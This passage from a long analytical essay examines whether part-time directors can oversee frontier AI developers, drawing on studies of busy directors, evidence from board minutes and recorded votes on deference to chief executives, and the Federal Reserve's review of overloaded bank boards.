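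Members can go further by dividing the card among themselves. Audit committees have four members on average, according to Sikora, so each would read about 63 pages in just over two hours, leaving nearly eight hours for questions and discussion. The member with the security background could take the chapter on cyberattacks, for example. But only one member will have read any given page, and the others will mostly have to trust that person's summary.

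Even this budget is optimistic, because OpenAI's committee, by its chair's account, covers all of safety and security. Its members also have to follow incidents, attempts to steal models and the company's internal use of models before release. If members spent half of their ten hours on those subjects, each would be back to five hours per release. That is more than an ordinary director has in any row of the table, but still too little to read a card alone.

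### Preparation, briefing and delegation

A defender of part-time boards would say that directors don't need to read every page. To oversee a process, directors need to know how the testing was organised and where it nearly failed, which they could learn from a good ten-page summary in twenty minutes. Survey totals combine preparation, meetings and travel, so they don't show how much time directors spend reading such summaries.

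The quality of the briefing probably matters more than its length. Davis points out that a typical board has no permanent staff and relies on a company secretary or general counsel, who may be scrupulous but works for management. If that person's summary leaves out a disputed test, a director could read it carefully and still not know about the test. Some boards seem to be looking for other sources. In the survey that van der Oord and Sikora report, more than 45% of directors said their boards were talking more between meetings, and 44% said their boards were spending more time with senior managers. The aim was better oversight of strategy, but directors could also hear about doubts over a model in these conversations.

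Delegating the reading would save directors the most time. One adviser with the right training could read all twelve system cards in 100 hours, a small part of a working year, and tell the directors which pages to read. The directors would then depend on the adviser's judgement, which whoever hired the adviser could influence.

Surveys that ask directors only how many hours they work don't show how they use the time. For example, two directors could each report spending three hours on a release. One might have read the first 90 pages of the system card, while the other spent twenty minutes on a short memo from an outside evaluator, an hour on the phone with the tester who was least happy with the results, and the rest on the sections that tester complained about.

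## Whether overcommitted directors monitor worse: statistical studies

Surveys of hours cannot show whether an extra hour of a director's time helps the company. Economists have tried to find out by comparing companies whose directors are overcommitted with those whose directors are not. Public companies must disclose who sits on their boards, so researchers can count each director's seats going back decades. In most of these studies, a busy director is an outside director with three or more seats.

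Comparing companies with busy and less busy directors can easily mislead, because companies do not choose directors at random. Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003) found in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* that directors collect more seats when their companies perform well. Suppose a talented director adds 2% to a company's value, and the distraction of two other boards takes 2% away. The company would look no different from one with an ordinary director on a single board, and a researcher might conclude that extra seats do no harm. A researcher might also blame extra seats for harm they did not cause. A chief executive who dominates the board may prefer directors with little time for questions, and the company may then do badly because of the chief executive.

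### Boards with a busy majority

In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), Fich and Shivdasani followed 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more seats at public companies, as about a fifth of boards were. Their regressions compared each company with itself over time to remove the influence of lasting traits such as its history or culture. When a company had a busy board, its ratio of market value to book value was about 0.04 lower, roughly the effect earlier research had found for adding a ninth director to a board of eight. Its return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower, a difference Fich and Shivdasani do not consider particularly large.

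Their result on dismissals is more relevant to oversight. When a company's return on assets fell by 50% relative to its industry, the chance that the board would force out the chief executive rose by 3.52 percentage points if most outside directors were not busy, but by only 0.59 points if they were. Among boards with enough outsiders to count as independent, the increases were 6.94 and 1.54 points. A board could therefore qualify as independent and still respond to bad results about as weakly as a board of insiders. But the estimates depend on only 58 forced departures in 2,844 company-years, so a few different decisions could have changed them a lot.

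The results also depend on how busyness is measured. Fich and Shivdasani class Clorox's board in 1993 as busy because half of its outside directors held three or more seats. The outside directors of the casino company MGM Grand averaged more seats that year, 3.66 to Clorox's 2.66, but only because one of the three held eight, so Fich and Shivdasani class its board as not busy. When they used the average number of seats instead, as Ferris and colleagues had done, they found no significant link with company value. Their own measure makes sense, since one overstretched director matters less if the others are paying attention, but their finding deserves some caution because it disappears under another reasonable definition.

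Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, raises a deeper objection to comparing a company with itself over time. Most changes in the total number of seats a board's directors hold happen because directors join or leave, so the board's talent changes along with its workload. Separating the two requires something that changes how busy directors are without changing who sits on the board.

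### The same directors with more or less time

Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, used the deaths of independent directors to study the effects of a heavier workload on the surviving directors. When an independent director dies, colleagues on the same committee have to take over some of the work, which leaves them less time for any other boards. Colleagues on other committees take on less extra work, so they provide a comparison group. The researchers found 633 such deaths between 1988 and 2007 and looked at share prices at the other companies where the surviving directors had seats.

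After a sudden death, those companies lost 1.55% of their value on average if the surviving director had shared a committee with the person who died, and gained a statistically insignificant 0.19% if not. The fall was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee. Afterwards, the affected companies' earnings figures became less reliable and their chief executives received more favorable pay. For a company worth $10 billion, the gap of 1.74 percentage points is $174 million, which seems a large effect for the loss of part of one outside director's attention. Investors may have overreacted, although the fall tended to persist.

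Hauser studied the opposite change. When one company buys another, most of the acquired company's directors lose their seats and have more time for their remaining boards. For each seat a director lost, return on assets rose by about 0.3% at the director's other companies, or nearly $6 million in operating income for the median S&P 1500 company. The gains were greatest where directors had to travel long distances. Directors who lost a seat also became about 4% more likely to join a committee on each remaining board. Hauser found no sign of the same effect after failed takeover bids, which suggests that the spare time mattered more than anything directors learned from the takeover process. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the study with more data and confirmed the main results.

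Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, used a broader definition of distraction. They counted directors as distracted if they had a serious illness, won a major award, or had an important role at another company that was going through a merger, an investigation, a change of chief executive or a period of poor performance. The distraction had to last for at least half the year, or a quarter of it for an illness. Among S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013, 21.9% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year. Distraction raised the chance that a director would miss at least a quarter of board meetings by 1.2 percentage points, a large increase relative to the 2.4% of all independent directors whose attendance was that poor.

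When the distracted share of a board rose by one standard deviation, return on assets fell by 2.9%, for example from 10% to about 9.7%. The results held when Masulis and Zhang used only personal distractions and events unrelated to poor performance. This check was needed because the most common distraction, a falling share price at another company, could mean that the director was bad at both jobs.

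They also found that the quality of the accounts suffered mainly when distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and that acquisitions went worse mainly when the distracted directors had experience of acquisitions. Such distraction could be serious for an AI developer with only one or two directors who can follow a dispute about test methods. If one of them is ill for three months, average attendance will barely change, but the board may have nobody left who can tell whether an answer makes sense.

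These designs are much more convincing than counting seats, and studies that use them mostly find that taking away a director's time does some harm. The findings vary more on how managers respond to weaker oversight. In *Director Attention and Firm Value*, Renjie and Verwijmeren identified distracted directors by looking for upheavals in unrelated industries where those directors held other seats. Distracted directors attended fewer meetings and their companies lost value, but the managers became less active. The study therefore doesn't support the fear among critics of AI developers that unsupervised managers will move too fast.

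### Newly listed companies and busy directors

The main evidence on the other side is *Are busy boards detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013), which found that busy boards add to the value of newly listed companies. The study covered American companies that went public between 1996 and 2008, focusing particularly on those backed by venture capital. In a 2011 summary of the working paper, Field and colleagues reported that 49% of the venture-backed companies had busy boards. This is more than twice the share among the large companies that Fich and Shivdasani studied, though partly because Field and colleagues also counted seats at private companies.

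One argument for busy directors is that a young company has little experience of public markets and needs advice from people who have more. Busy directors turned out to be more experienced and better connected than other directors. One executive said that a twenty-minute conversation with a director who sat on nineteen other boards "is worth hours from a less experienced mentor". The owners of a company about to list also have good reason to choose its board carefully, since investors will pay less for a badly governed company. If they keep choosing busy directors, they presumably expect to gain from them.

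The benefits extended to all but the most established companies. *Busy Boards, Firm Performance and Operating Risk* cites an international study by Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao that similarly found that busy boards lowered market-to-book ratios and profits in general, but not at younger companies. Bilney (2013), in a digest also titled *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, adds that Field and colleagues could not reproduce the harm even among larger companies without venture backing, so the studies disagree about more than young companies.

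The study measured performance one year after listing, which is long enough for an introduction to a customer or banker to help the company but perhaps too short for weak supervision to cause visible trouble. And founders may like busy directors partly because those directors leave them alone.

These results are compatible with those of Falato and colleagues, who found that younger companies lost more value when their directors became busier. Field and colleagues compare companies that have busy directors with companies that have other, usually less experienced, directors, while Falato and colleagues examine what happens when the same director has less time. A young company can gain from a busy, well-connected director and still suffer when that director becomes busier, because it relied on the director more than an older company would.

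A defender of Anthropic's board could cite this evidence, since the company has only just gone public. The evidence would be more persuasive if Anthropic mainly needed advice on how to behave as a listed company.

### Why advising and monitoring differ

Advising means helping managers decide what to do, while monitoring means checking what they have done and stepping in if necessary. Experience from other boards carries over to advising, so a director who has taken five companies through a stock market listing can advise a sixth well with little preparation. But that experience can't replace reading the company's own papers, which monitoring requires. To notice that managers have quietly changed how they report a risk, a director has to have read last quarter's papers as well as this quarter's.

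Managers also treat advising and monitoring differently. They want advice, so they will seek out a busy director and explain the problem clearly. They have less reason to help a director who is looking for their mistakes. Masulis and Zhang point out that a distracted director finds it harder to gather information and so relies more on what management provides. This reliance harms monitoring much more than it harms advice.

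CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* describes a study that tried to separate the effects of directors' busyness from those of their connections to other boards. It found that connections help directors advise on strategy but have no significant effect on monitoring. How well directors monitor financial reporting depends most on how busy they are. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Company board connections* (2017) reports that companies spend more on research and file more patents abroad when their directors also join other boards, particularly those of companies in the same field of technology.

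This is some of the most relevant work on research-intensive companies, though it mainly concerns the advice directors give. More research is usually good for shareholders, but at a frontier AI developer it could lead to more dangerous models sooner. An increase in research is therefore not evidence that the board is controlling the risk.

In principle, a second seat could also improve monitoring. Ljungqvist and Raff (2017), in *Busy Directors*, built a mathematical model in which checking one company can make it easier or harder to check another. Whether a busy director helps or harms shareholders depends partly on which is true, and partly on whether directors respond to a diligent colleague by working harder or by leaving the work to that colleague. For AI safety, a director would learn the most from a seat at a rival developer, where they could compare test methods and see which warnings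 each company had taken seriously, but American antitrust law discourages directors from sitting on competitors' boards. Directors are allowed to sit on the board of a streaming service or a drug company, but they would learn much less there about dangerous models.

### Recent work on roles and shared attention

In newer research, Gai and Cheng question whether the number of seats is the right thing to measure. Two directors with three seats each can have very different workloads if one chairs a board and the other only attends. Their study, *The Effect of Board Leadership Roles and Committee Responsibilities on Governance Effectiveness*, covers more than 3,000 American boards between 1999 and 2023 and what each director did on them. They explain in the Journal of Management Studies' *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?* that oversight was weaker when directors held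 more leadership roles or sat on the same type of committee at several companies, and stronger when directors served on a mix of committees.

The second result counts slightly against the idea of professional safety directors, specialists who would sit on the safety committees of several companies. Gai and Cheng advise against making one person the audit expert on every board. But their evidence concerns established committees, for which most boards can find several competent members. A developer that cannot find a second director who understands model testing may have to accept the specialist, even if that person is overcommitted.

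Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) argue in *Board Overload* that the scarcest resource is the attention of the board as a group. Boards have barely grown or added meetings, while regulators and investors have kept adding subjects for them to cover. On this view, a director could resign from every other board and still have only twenty minutes to discuss an AI model with colleagues, because that is all the agenda allows. They interviewed directors and compiled data on meetings, but did not estimate how much harm the shortage does. Their argument is plausible and helps explain why studies of individual directors often find modest effects on the whole company.

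### Technology companies and physical harm

Few of these studies single out technology companies. University at Buffalo (2020) describes a study of directors who resigned from one board but stayed on others. Share prices at the companies where they stayed rose over the next three days, and rose more when the director had specialised expertise or when the company was small or in a risky sector such as technology. The directors then became more involved and did not look for new seats. If investors were right, technology companies gain more than most when their directors are less busy. But investors were pricing expected profits, and the risk they had in mind was probably financial.

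*Busy Directors and The Occurrence of Corporate Environmental Misconduct* (Abebe, Jones and Acharya, 2020) comes closest to a study of public harm. In ten years of data on 492 S&P 500 companies, those with at least one busy director had more environmental violations and were more likely to have any at all. The link was clear only among companies not included in a ranking of ethical businesses.

This result does not deserve much weight. Abebe and colleagues list controls for company size and age but not for industry, and an oil refiner has far more opportunities to break environmental law than a software company. They try to correct for how companies choose directors, but they have no outside event that changed directors' workloads. A recorded violation may also be minor. Kress's *Board to Death* claims more boldly that overcommitted directors at the largest American financial institutions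 could contribute to the next financial crisis. Share-price data could not confirm that possibility before a crisis happened.

### What carries over to AI developers

Studies of this kind will probably never show directly whether busy directors make an AI catastrophe more likely. Suppose a frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a busy board raises it to 1.5%. A researcher would need about 15,500 company-years of data, split equally between busy and other boards, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The six companies that signed the White House accord would take more than 2,500 years to produce that much data.

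Share value and return on assets are poor substitutes for a measure of safety oversight. A safety committee might delay a profitable model for two months because the tests look unreliable. If the share price then fell, the committee would count in most of these studies as a little worse than one that had not read the board papers.

The results on accounting quality carry over better. An audit committee checks figures prepared by managers who often want them to look better, much as a safety committee checks test results prepared by managers who want to release a model. Falato and colleagues, and Masulis and Zhang, both found that financial reporting got worse when independent directors lost time, and the second study traced the problem mainly to members of the audit committee. This is decent evidence that directors assigned to check management's reports need time and attention to do it well.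 Audit committees can also rely on detailed accounting rules and outside auditors, so a safety committee with neither might suffer more from distraction.

The usual definition of a busy director also leaves out some demands on a director's time. Fich and Shivdasani ignored seats at private companies and charities, so neither Hastings's seat at Bloomberg nor a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would count. The definition also excludes a serving chief executive with one outside directorship and a professor who chairs a safety committee. Directors of AI developers could therefore have very little time and still not be classed as busy.

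Studies of directors with demanding main jobs are more relevant here. *When asking a busy person can backfire*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes research on 8,169 executives who sat on other companies' boards between 1996 and 2016. When their own employer's shares were in the worst-performing fifth, they were more likely to miss those boards' meetings. The study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also found that companies gained less when the director who lost another seat was a chief executive or finance chief. These executives probably spent much of the freed time on their main jobs. An AI developer may therefore gain less from asking a serving chief executive to give up other boards than from choosing a director without a full-time job.

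Masulis and Zhang left out companies with dual-class shares, which give some owners extra votes, and companies where one director held more than half of the shares, because independent directors have much less influence there. Anthropic and OpenAI look more like these excluded companies than the ones studied, given the power of Anthropic's co-founders and of the OpenAI Foundation. Distraction may matter less at such companies because even attentive directors could do little.

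Most importantly, these studies compare part-time directors with one another. Directors of public companies report spending roughly 242 hours a year on each board, so a director who goes from three boards to one frees about 480 hours, but may spend few of them on the remaining board. A full-time director would work about 2,000 hours a year, more than eight times the usual commitment, and no outside director in these samples did that. The benefit of extra time could level off well before 2,000 hours, or it could jump once a director has enough time to talk to engineers and follow a single test from start to finish.

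Giving directors more time will not help much if they are too close to management. Masulis and Zhang also looked at outside directors with ties to the company, such as business dealings, and found no significant effect on company value when these directors were distracted. Apparently they had been monitoring too little for the distraction to make much difference.

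## Whether boards defer to chief executives: minutes, votes and interviews

Directors can have plenty of free time and no business ties to a company, and still approve whatever its chief executive proposes. According to the thesis of managerial hegemony, this is normal because executives control the board in practice through information, agendas and the choice of directors, even where the board is legally responsible for overseeing them. If the thesis holds at AI developers, giving directors more hours would achieve little, because they would still approve the same proposals.

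### What directors told interviewers

The thesis that boards defer to chief executives owes much to Myles Mace of Harvard Business School, who interviewed executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). According to *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), Mace concluded that boards gave advice, imposed some discipline, and acted in a crisis if the company needed a new chief executive. He concluded that the discipline was mild and came mostly from executives knowing they would periodically have to face a board "made up largely of their peers".

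Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver were even more critical of boards in *Pawns or Potentates* (1989). One director told them that "directors are sounding boards for management", who offer opinions on general policy and their judgement when a problem comes up. Lorsch wrote 25 years later that boards had acted more like pawns and that chief executives had usually made the major decisions. *Governance Without a Shared Purpose?* reports that directors were also confused about whom they answered to. At an AI developer, a director who feels answerable only to shareholders may give little weight to harm to everyone else.

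Other directors have described a much more active job. Adams and colleagues cite a survey by Demb and Neubauer, published in 1992, in which 75% of respondents said they set strategy or the company's overall direction. Only 45% mentioned overseeing top management. The contrast with Lorsch and MacIver may partly reflect differences between countries, since few of these directors were American, and may also reflect how directors like to see themselves.

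Boards have probably become less passive since Mace studied them. Lorsch thinks so, and Adams and colleagues note that dismissals of chief executives have become more common since the 1970s. The interviews therefore show how executives can dominate a board, but they are a poor guide to how common this is now.

### Control of information and the agenda

A chief executive can stop reporting bad news to the board. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) describes a case at an Israeli company, based on short interviews with directors there. Its young chief executive was good at launching projects but worse at running daily operations. The operating figures sent to the board got worse, and eventually the chief executive stopped reporting them. It took the directors many months to agree that they wanted someone else. Some made this clear, and the chief executive found another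 job.

Those directors had been receiving the figures regularly, so they could notice when the figures stopped, but the directors of an AI developer may never learn that a worrying test exists. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can detect managers' wrongdoing directly, and think boards depend at best on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive in 2023 have since said they were poorly informed.

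Whoever controls the agenda determines which decisions reach the board, and in what form. When another Israeli company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about the negotiations, chose the new partner, and then reported the choice as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. A developer's managers could handle a model release similarly, telling directors about it at each stage without ever asking them whether it should happen.

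Executives can also make a board's refusal seem more serious than it is. At two of the companies, directors wanted large cuts in the proposed budget. One board insisted and got a new budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that the board's interference verged on a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget at the same meeting. They had the power to insist on cuts but apparently did not want to start a fight over the chief executive's job.

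### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A chief executive who helps choose the directors may have little need to hide anything from them. American stock exchanges reduced chief executives' direct role in nominations after 2002. But Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, observe that chief executives still at least approve the list of candidates, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. Bowen, in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, similarly argues that a chief executive can weaken changes the rules impose.

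Coles and colleagues measured this influence by the share of "co-opted" directors, those who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Between 1996 and 2010, co-opted directors held 47% of the seats on the average board in their sample of American listed companies. When the share rose by one standard deviation, the link between poor performance and the forced departure of the chief executive weakened by about two-thirds. Chief executives' pay also rose, without becoming more dependent on results.

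Co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive, seemed to monitor about as weakly when they were legally independent as when they were not. Monitoring was stronger where more independent directors had joined before the chief executive, but these directors held only 35% of seats on average.

Coles and colleagues could not reliably tell which chief executives had been forced out, so they counted all who left before the age of 60. Successful chief executives also stay longer and so see more directors arrive, which could make co-option look like the reason they keep their jobs. The results held when the researchers accounted for the chief executive's time in office, and mostly held in a comparison based on the 2002 rule changes, which had forced some companies to appoint new independent directors. That comparison is useful, but it cannot fully separate the effect of co-option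 from that of independence, because the rules increased both on those boards.

### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) uses a mathematical model to show how appointing tougher directors could backfire. The model starts from the fact that an American board both advises the chief executive and monitors the chief executive's decisions. In both roles, the board depends on the chief executive for information about the company.

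In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the projects open to the company and decides whether to tell the directors. The directors gather some information of their own and decide how closely to monitor. They choose the project if their monitoring succeeds; otherwise the chief executive chooses, with their advice. The chief executive likes getting advice and dislikes losing control. Telling the board more improves the advice but also makes the directors better able to interfere.

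Suppose that full disclosure would improve the board's advice by an amount worth 10 to the chief executive, who would lose 50 if the board took over the decision. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of that happening from 5% to 15%, an expected loss of 5, so the chief executive tells the directors everything. With a tough board, disclosure raises the chance from 20% to 60%, an expected loss of 20, so the chief executive stays quiet. The tough board therefore takes control 20% of the time, only slightly more often than the friendly board's 15%, and knows much less when it does.

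Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a friendlier board. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a later model with a similar trade-off, in which boards dominated by academics or former regulators tend to be aggressive because these directors care about their reputations. AI developers might also want academics and former officials on a safety committee.

If the model is roughly right, defenders of generalist directors should be worried. In the model, the chief executive is frank with directors only to get good advice. A director who knows nothing about testing AI models can offer little advice on it, so the chief executive gains almost nothing by mentioning a doubtful test result.

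But the model leaves out some remedies. Directors could get information from testers and outside evaluators, which would make them depend less on the chief executive's candour. They could also punish concealment, an option Adams and Ferreira set aside because part-time directors may not know what they should have been told. Punishment would work better if the board had agreed in advance which test results it must receive. Separating the board's monitoring and advisory roles could also help, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that committees can partly do this. A safety committee that only monitors would at least not discourage the chief executive from asking the rest of the board for advice on strategy.

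### A year of minutes from eleven companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach used minutes to study what directors had said in meetings. This avoided relying on directors' memories, as interviews do, or on a model's assumptions. Eleven Israeli companies gave them complete, uncensored minutes for one year each, between 2007 and 2009. The state owned nine of the companies outright and about half of the other two. Schwartz-Ziv read 4,758 pages of minutes, from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

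On average, 67% of the issues boards discussed were supervisory, such as audits, financial reports and contracts. Only 1% concerned strategy, whereas 75% of Demb and Neubauer's respondents said they set strategy. Boards received updates more often than they made decisions, and in 99% of their decisions they had only one option to consider.

The boards also rarely disagreed with the chief executive. They rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9% of cases and partly in another 1.5%, a total of 2.5% before rounding. On business matters, the rate of disagreement was only 1%. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach use the 2.5% figure in the version they published in 2013. The abstract of the 2011 working paper gives the rate as 3.3%, but the body of the paper gives that figure as the share of votes that were not unanimous. Both versions cover eleven companies, although NBER's *What Do Boards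 Really Do?* (2012), a short digest of the working paper, mentions nine.

The minutes also record plenty of board activity, even though these numbers look like deference. Boards asked for more information on 8% of issues and took an initiative on another 8.1%, such as changing a detail or writing a new policy. One board spent two meetings on which employees should get a company car. In 63% of meetings, directors requested information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach therefore call the boards "active monitors".

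These readings differ partly because one counts issues and the other counts meetings. Directors took an active step on 19.2% of issues, but a meeting counts as active if it includes even one, such as a question about company cars. An average meeting covered about six issues, so if the active steps had fallen at random, about 73% of meetings would have included at least one. The 63% figure is therefore compatible with a board that accepts most of what it hears.

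Classifying issues as supervisory or managerial doesn't settle the matter either. The supervisory category includes approving minutes and choosing a chair for the meeting. Appointing or dismissing an executive counts as managerial, even though a monitoring board exists largely to do that. The 67% figure describes what was on the agenda, and a board could reach it without examining anything closely.

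The deeper disagreement is over how a monitoring board should be expected to vote. If directors choose a chief executive, let that person run the company and step in only when results are bad, they should approve nearly everything until they dismiss the chief executive. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were doing so. In at least two cases the board had forced the departure, though public information did not reveal this. Directors who could force out a chief executive were not under that person's control, however they voted on the budget.

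Votes also don't show how carefully a board examined a proposal. The boards of two large companies each approved an expensive early retirement plan. One accepted a single total for the cost, although the chief executive did not explain what it included. The other received detailed figures, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and waited until the next meeting for the answers.

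One board's handling of an accounting dispute suggests what a safety committee might do when its experts disagree. The board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that gave very different financial results. The directors refused to choose and told the two sides to agree on one set. They chose only after months of dispute, when they had no alternative, and an AI developer might not have that long to wait.

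Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach accept that the companies they studied are unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and better-paid directors might well be more active. The minutes also omit private conversations between directors and the chief executive. But minutes record doubts that directors expressed before voting, and many directors who argued against a proposal then voted for it.

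### Recorded votes in China

American companies do not have to publish how each director voted, but Chinese listed companies have had to disclose independent directors' dissent since 2004. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected every disclosed case up to 2012. They counted abstentions as dissent, because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour. Even so, they estimate that independent directors dissented at about 0.6% of board meetings. In most cases a single director dissented, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

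Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the colleagues who had voted the other way. Directors in their first term, who could still be reappointed, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors voting on the same proposal. Lawyers dissented most and heads of other companies least. Jiang and colleagues presume that the company heads sympathise with management. If this pattern holds in America, the current and former chief executives on Anthropic's board would not be the most likely directors to vote no.

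Incentives can also encourage directors to dissent. Dissenters later gained more board seats at other companies and were less likely to be penalized by regulators. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a newer study of Chinese votes, found that directors opposed management more often after regulators had punished someone in their network for negligence. A director who keeps voting yes may therefore be influenced by the personal risks of voting no, as well as by the quality of the proposals.

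Dissent rarely blocked a proposal, but it did warn outsiders. Newspapers wrote more about the company, its shares fell by 2% to 2.6%, and regulators almost always investigated. Dissent at an American AI developer would warn outsiders much less, because the vote would normally stay private. A director who lost the vote would have to resign or speak out to alert anyone, and a duty of confidentiality might limit what they could say.

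### Why few refusals can mean two things

A low rate of dissent could mean that directors approve bad proposals, or that managers no longer bring them any. Suppose managers at each of two AI developers prepare 100 proposals, ten of them reckless. At the first company, managers submit all 100 and the board refuses one of the reckless ones. At the second, managers expect the board to object, so they drop nine of the reckless proposals and submit 91. The board refuses the one reckless proposal that remains. The refusal rates are nearly the same, at 1% and 1.1%, but the first board has let nine reckless proposals through and the second none, so the rate of dissent is close to useless by itself as a measure of the quality of oversight.

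Jiang and colleagues found a hint that managers anticipate refusal. Second-term directors were more likely to dissent than first-term colleagues on the same board, but this difference disappeared when directors were compared across boards. The researchers infer that managers are less likely to put a bad proposal to directors who seem ready for a confrontation. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed any proposals that managers held back, but a sensible manager who wanted to avoid losing a vote would behave this way.

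A manager who expects the board to refuse a plan can drop it, but can also evade the board by splitting the plan into steps too small to need approval. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive would instead keep the plan and withhold information that might lead the board to refuse it. The votes would look the same in all three cases.

An investigator would need records from before the board meeting to tell whether directors deferred to the chief executive or managers had already anticipated the directors' objections. At an AI developer, the most useful records would be dated drafts of release plans, with the reasons for each change. If managers postponed a launch or added a safeguard because they expected the safety committee to object, the drafts and related messages should show it. The investigator could then compare the test results that staff had with those that reached the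 directors, to see whether managers had changed the plan or only how they presented it. Records of directors' questions would also help if they included the answers. The Israeli minutes often omitted the answers because managers supplied much of the information outside the meeting.

A change in the committee's membership would be another test. If managers start bringing safer proposals after a demanding director joins, the board is probably influencing them even if it never votes no. If the proposals stay the same and still pass, the new director has changed nothing. One change would prove little, since it might coincide with a new model or a public scandal, but several would be informative.

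### What founder control changes

None of the main studies covers a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, and the co-option measure works poorly for founder-led companies. If a founder has been chief executive from the start, almost every director joined later and so counts as co-opted. At Anthropic, this would include the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected, even though the Trust exists so that the founders and other shareholders don't choose those directors. For such a company, it is more useful to ask who chose each director, who can remove them, and how far the chief executive influenced the choice.

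In the Chinese votes, dissent was rarer where the largest shareholder owned more of the company, and more common where the next largest holdings were concentrated in fewer hands. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a powerful shareholder may have more say over who becomes an independent director, and so end up with directors who dissent less. Many of the largest shareholders were state bodies, which may behave differently from a founder. Still, the finding gives some reason to expect less open disagreement from the three Anthropic directors the co-founders' votes can elect than from the four the Trust chooses.

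Founder control also weakens the innocent explanation for a board that always agrees. Directors can reasonably defer to a chief executive if they could dismiss that person when things go wrong. The Israeli boards had this power and used it. Anthropic's board formally has it too, but if Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees together could overrule the Trust that elects most of its members. OpenAI has no founder with voting control, yet the chief executive its board dismissed in 2023 returned within a week. Directors who doubt that they could remove the chief executive have less reason to save their objections for a crisis, so their unbroken approval should be less reassuring.

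## What bank supervisors learned about overloaded boards

Votes and minutes give outsiders only a partial view of a board. Bank examiners can see much more, because they can read the papers directors receive, check the figures behind them, and question directors and managers separately. They do this at many banks, so they can also compare boards. Banks are therefore the best-documented parallel to AI developers, although examiners must keep most of what they see confidential.

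Banks also resemble AI developers in that their mistakes can badly hurt people who own none of their shares. Daniel Tarullo was a governor of the Federal Reserve, which supervises America's large banking groups. In *Corporate Governance and Prudential Regulation*, a 2014 speech to law professors, he pointed out that a bank's failure can damage the whole economy or cut off credit to a region or an industry. Shareholders bear only part of that loss, so directors who serve them faithfully may still accept too much risk. Tarullo asked whether the law should therefore change bank directors' duties.

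After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers and regulators mostly gave boards more to do. The Dodd-Frank Act required larger banking groups to set up a risk committee. From 2013, Federal Reserve examiners presented every formal criticism of a bank (a "matter requiring attention") to its board.

Tarullo thought regulators had become too quick to conclude that because a rule was important, the board should certify compliance with it. Some of the examiners' criticisms clearly belonged in front of the board, but directors who had to deal with all of them had less time for strategy and the main risks. He wanted boards to spend "more time overseeing the risk-management and control functions".

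### The overload finding

Three years later, the Federal Reserve reached much the same view in its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017). Its staff had spent several years reviewing how boards worked, particularly at the largest banks. They looked at what made boards effective, what got in their way, and how they influenced a bank's safety. They also talked to independent directors and reviewed the Federal Reserve's own instructions to boards.

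Bank supervisors concluded that boards often spent significant time on tasks outside their core role, which they defined as guiding strategy, deciding how much risk to take, holding senior managers to account, and protecting the independence of the staff who check risk. Many of the supervisors' instructions had also blurred the line between directors and managers by giving the same job to both.

The other main finding was that directors could be "overwhelmed by the quantity and complexity of information" unless they actively managed what they received. The Federal Reserve added that boards were at an inherent disadvantage because they depended on senior managers for the quality and availability of their information. A board can therefore receive five hundred pages of papers that leave out the one figure that would have worried the directors, and the length makes the omission harder to notice.

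This evidence comes from people who had seen many boards at work, which makes it more valuable than a survey. But the Federal Reserve published its conclusions without the underlying observations, so outsiders can't check how many boards were overloaded or by how much. The directors it consulted also had an interest in a lighter workload.

The rule on examiners' criticisms shows how boards could become overloaded. In remarks summarised in *FRB Governor Powell Discusses Reforms to Board of Directors Expectations*, Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, said a large bank could have more than a hundred criticisms open at once. At five minutes each, a hundred would take directors more than eight hours, which would fill a typical quarterly meeting. The rule had also led many boards to think they should help fix the problems. The Federal Reserve proposed sending most criticisms to senior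 managers. The board would get involved if the managers failed to act or if the problem lay in the board's own work.

### Fewer tasks and five attributes

The review identified 27 of the central bank's letters to examiners and banks that together contained more than 170 expectations of boards. One letter, from 1990, dealt with the use of "points" in settling foreign exchange contracts. Others covered farm loans and the conversion of trust funds into mutual funds. Each presumably seemed reasonable to the people who wrote it, but nobody had been keeping track of the total.

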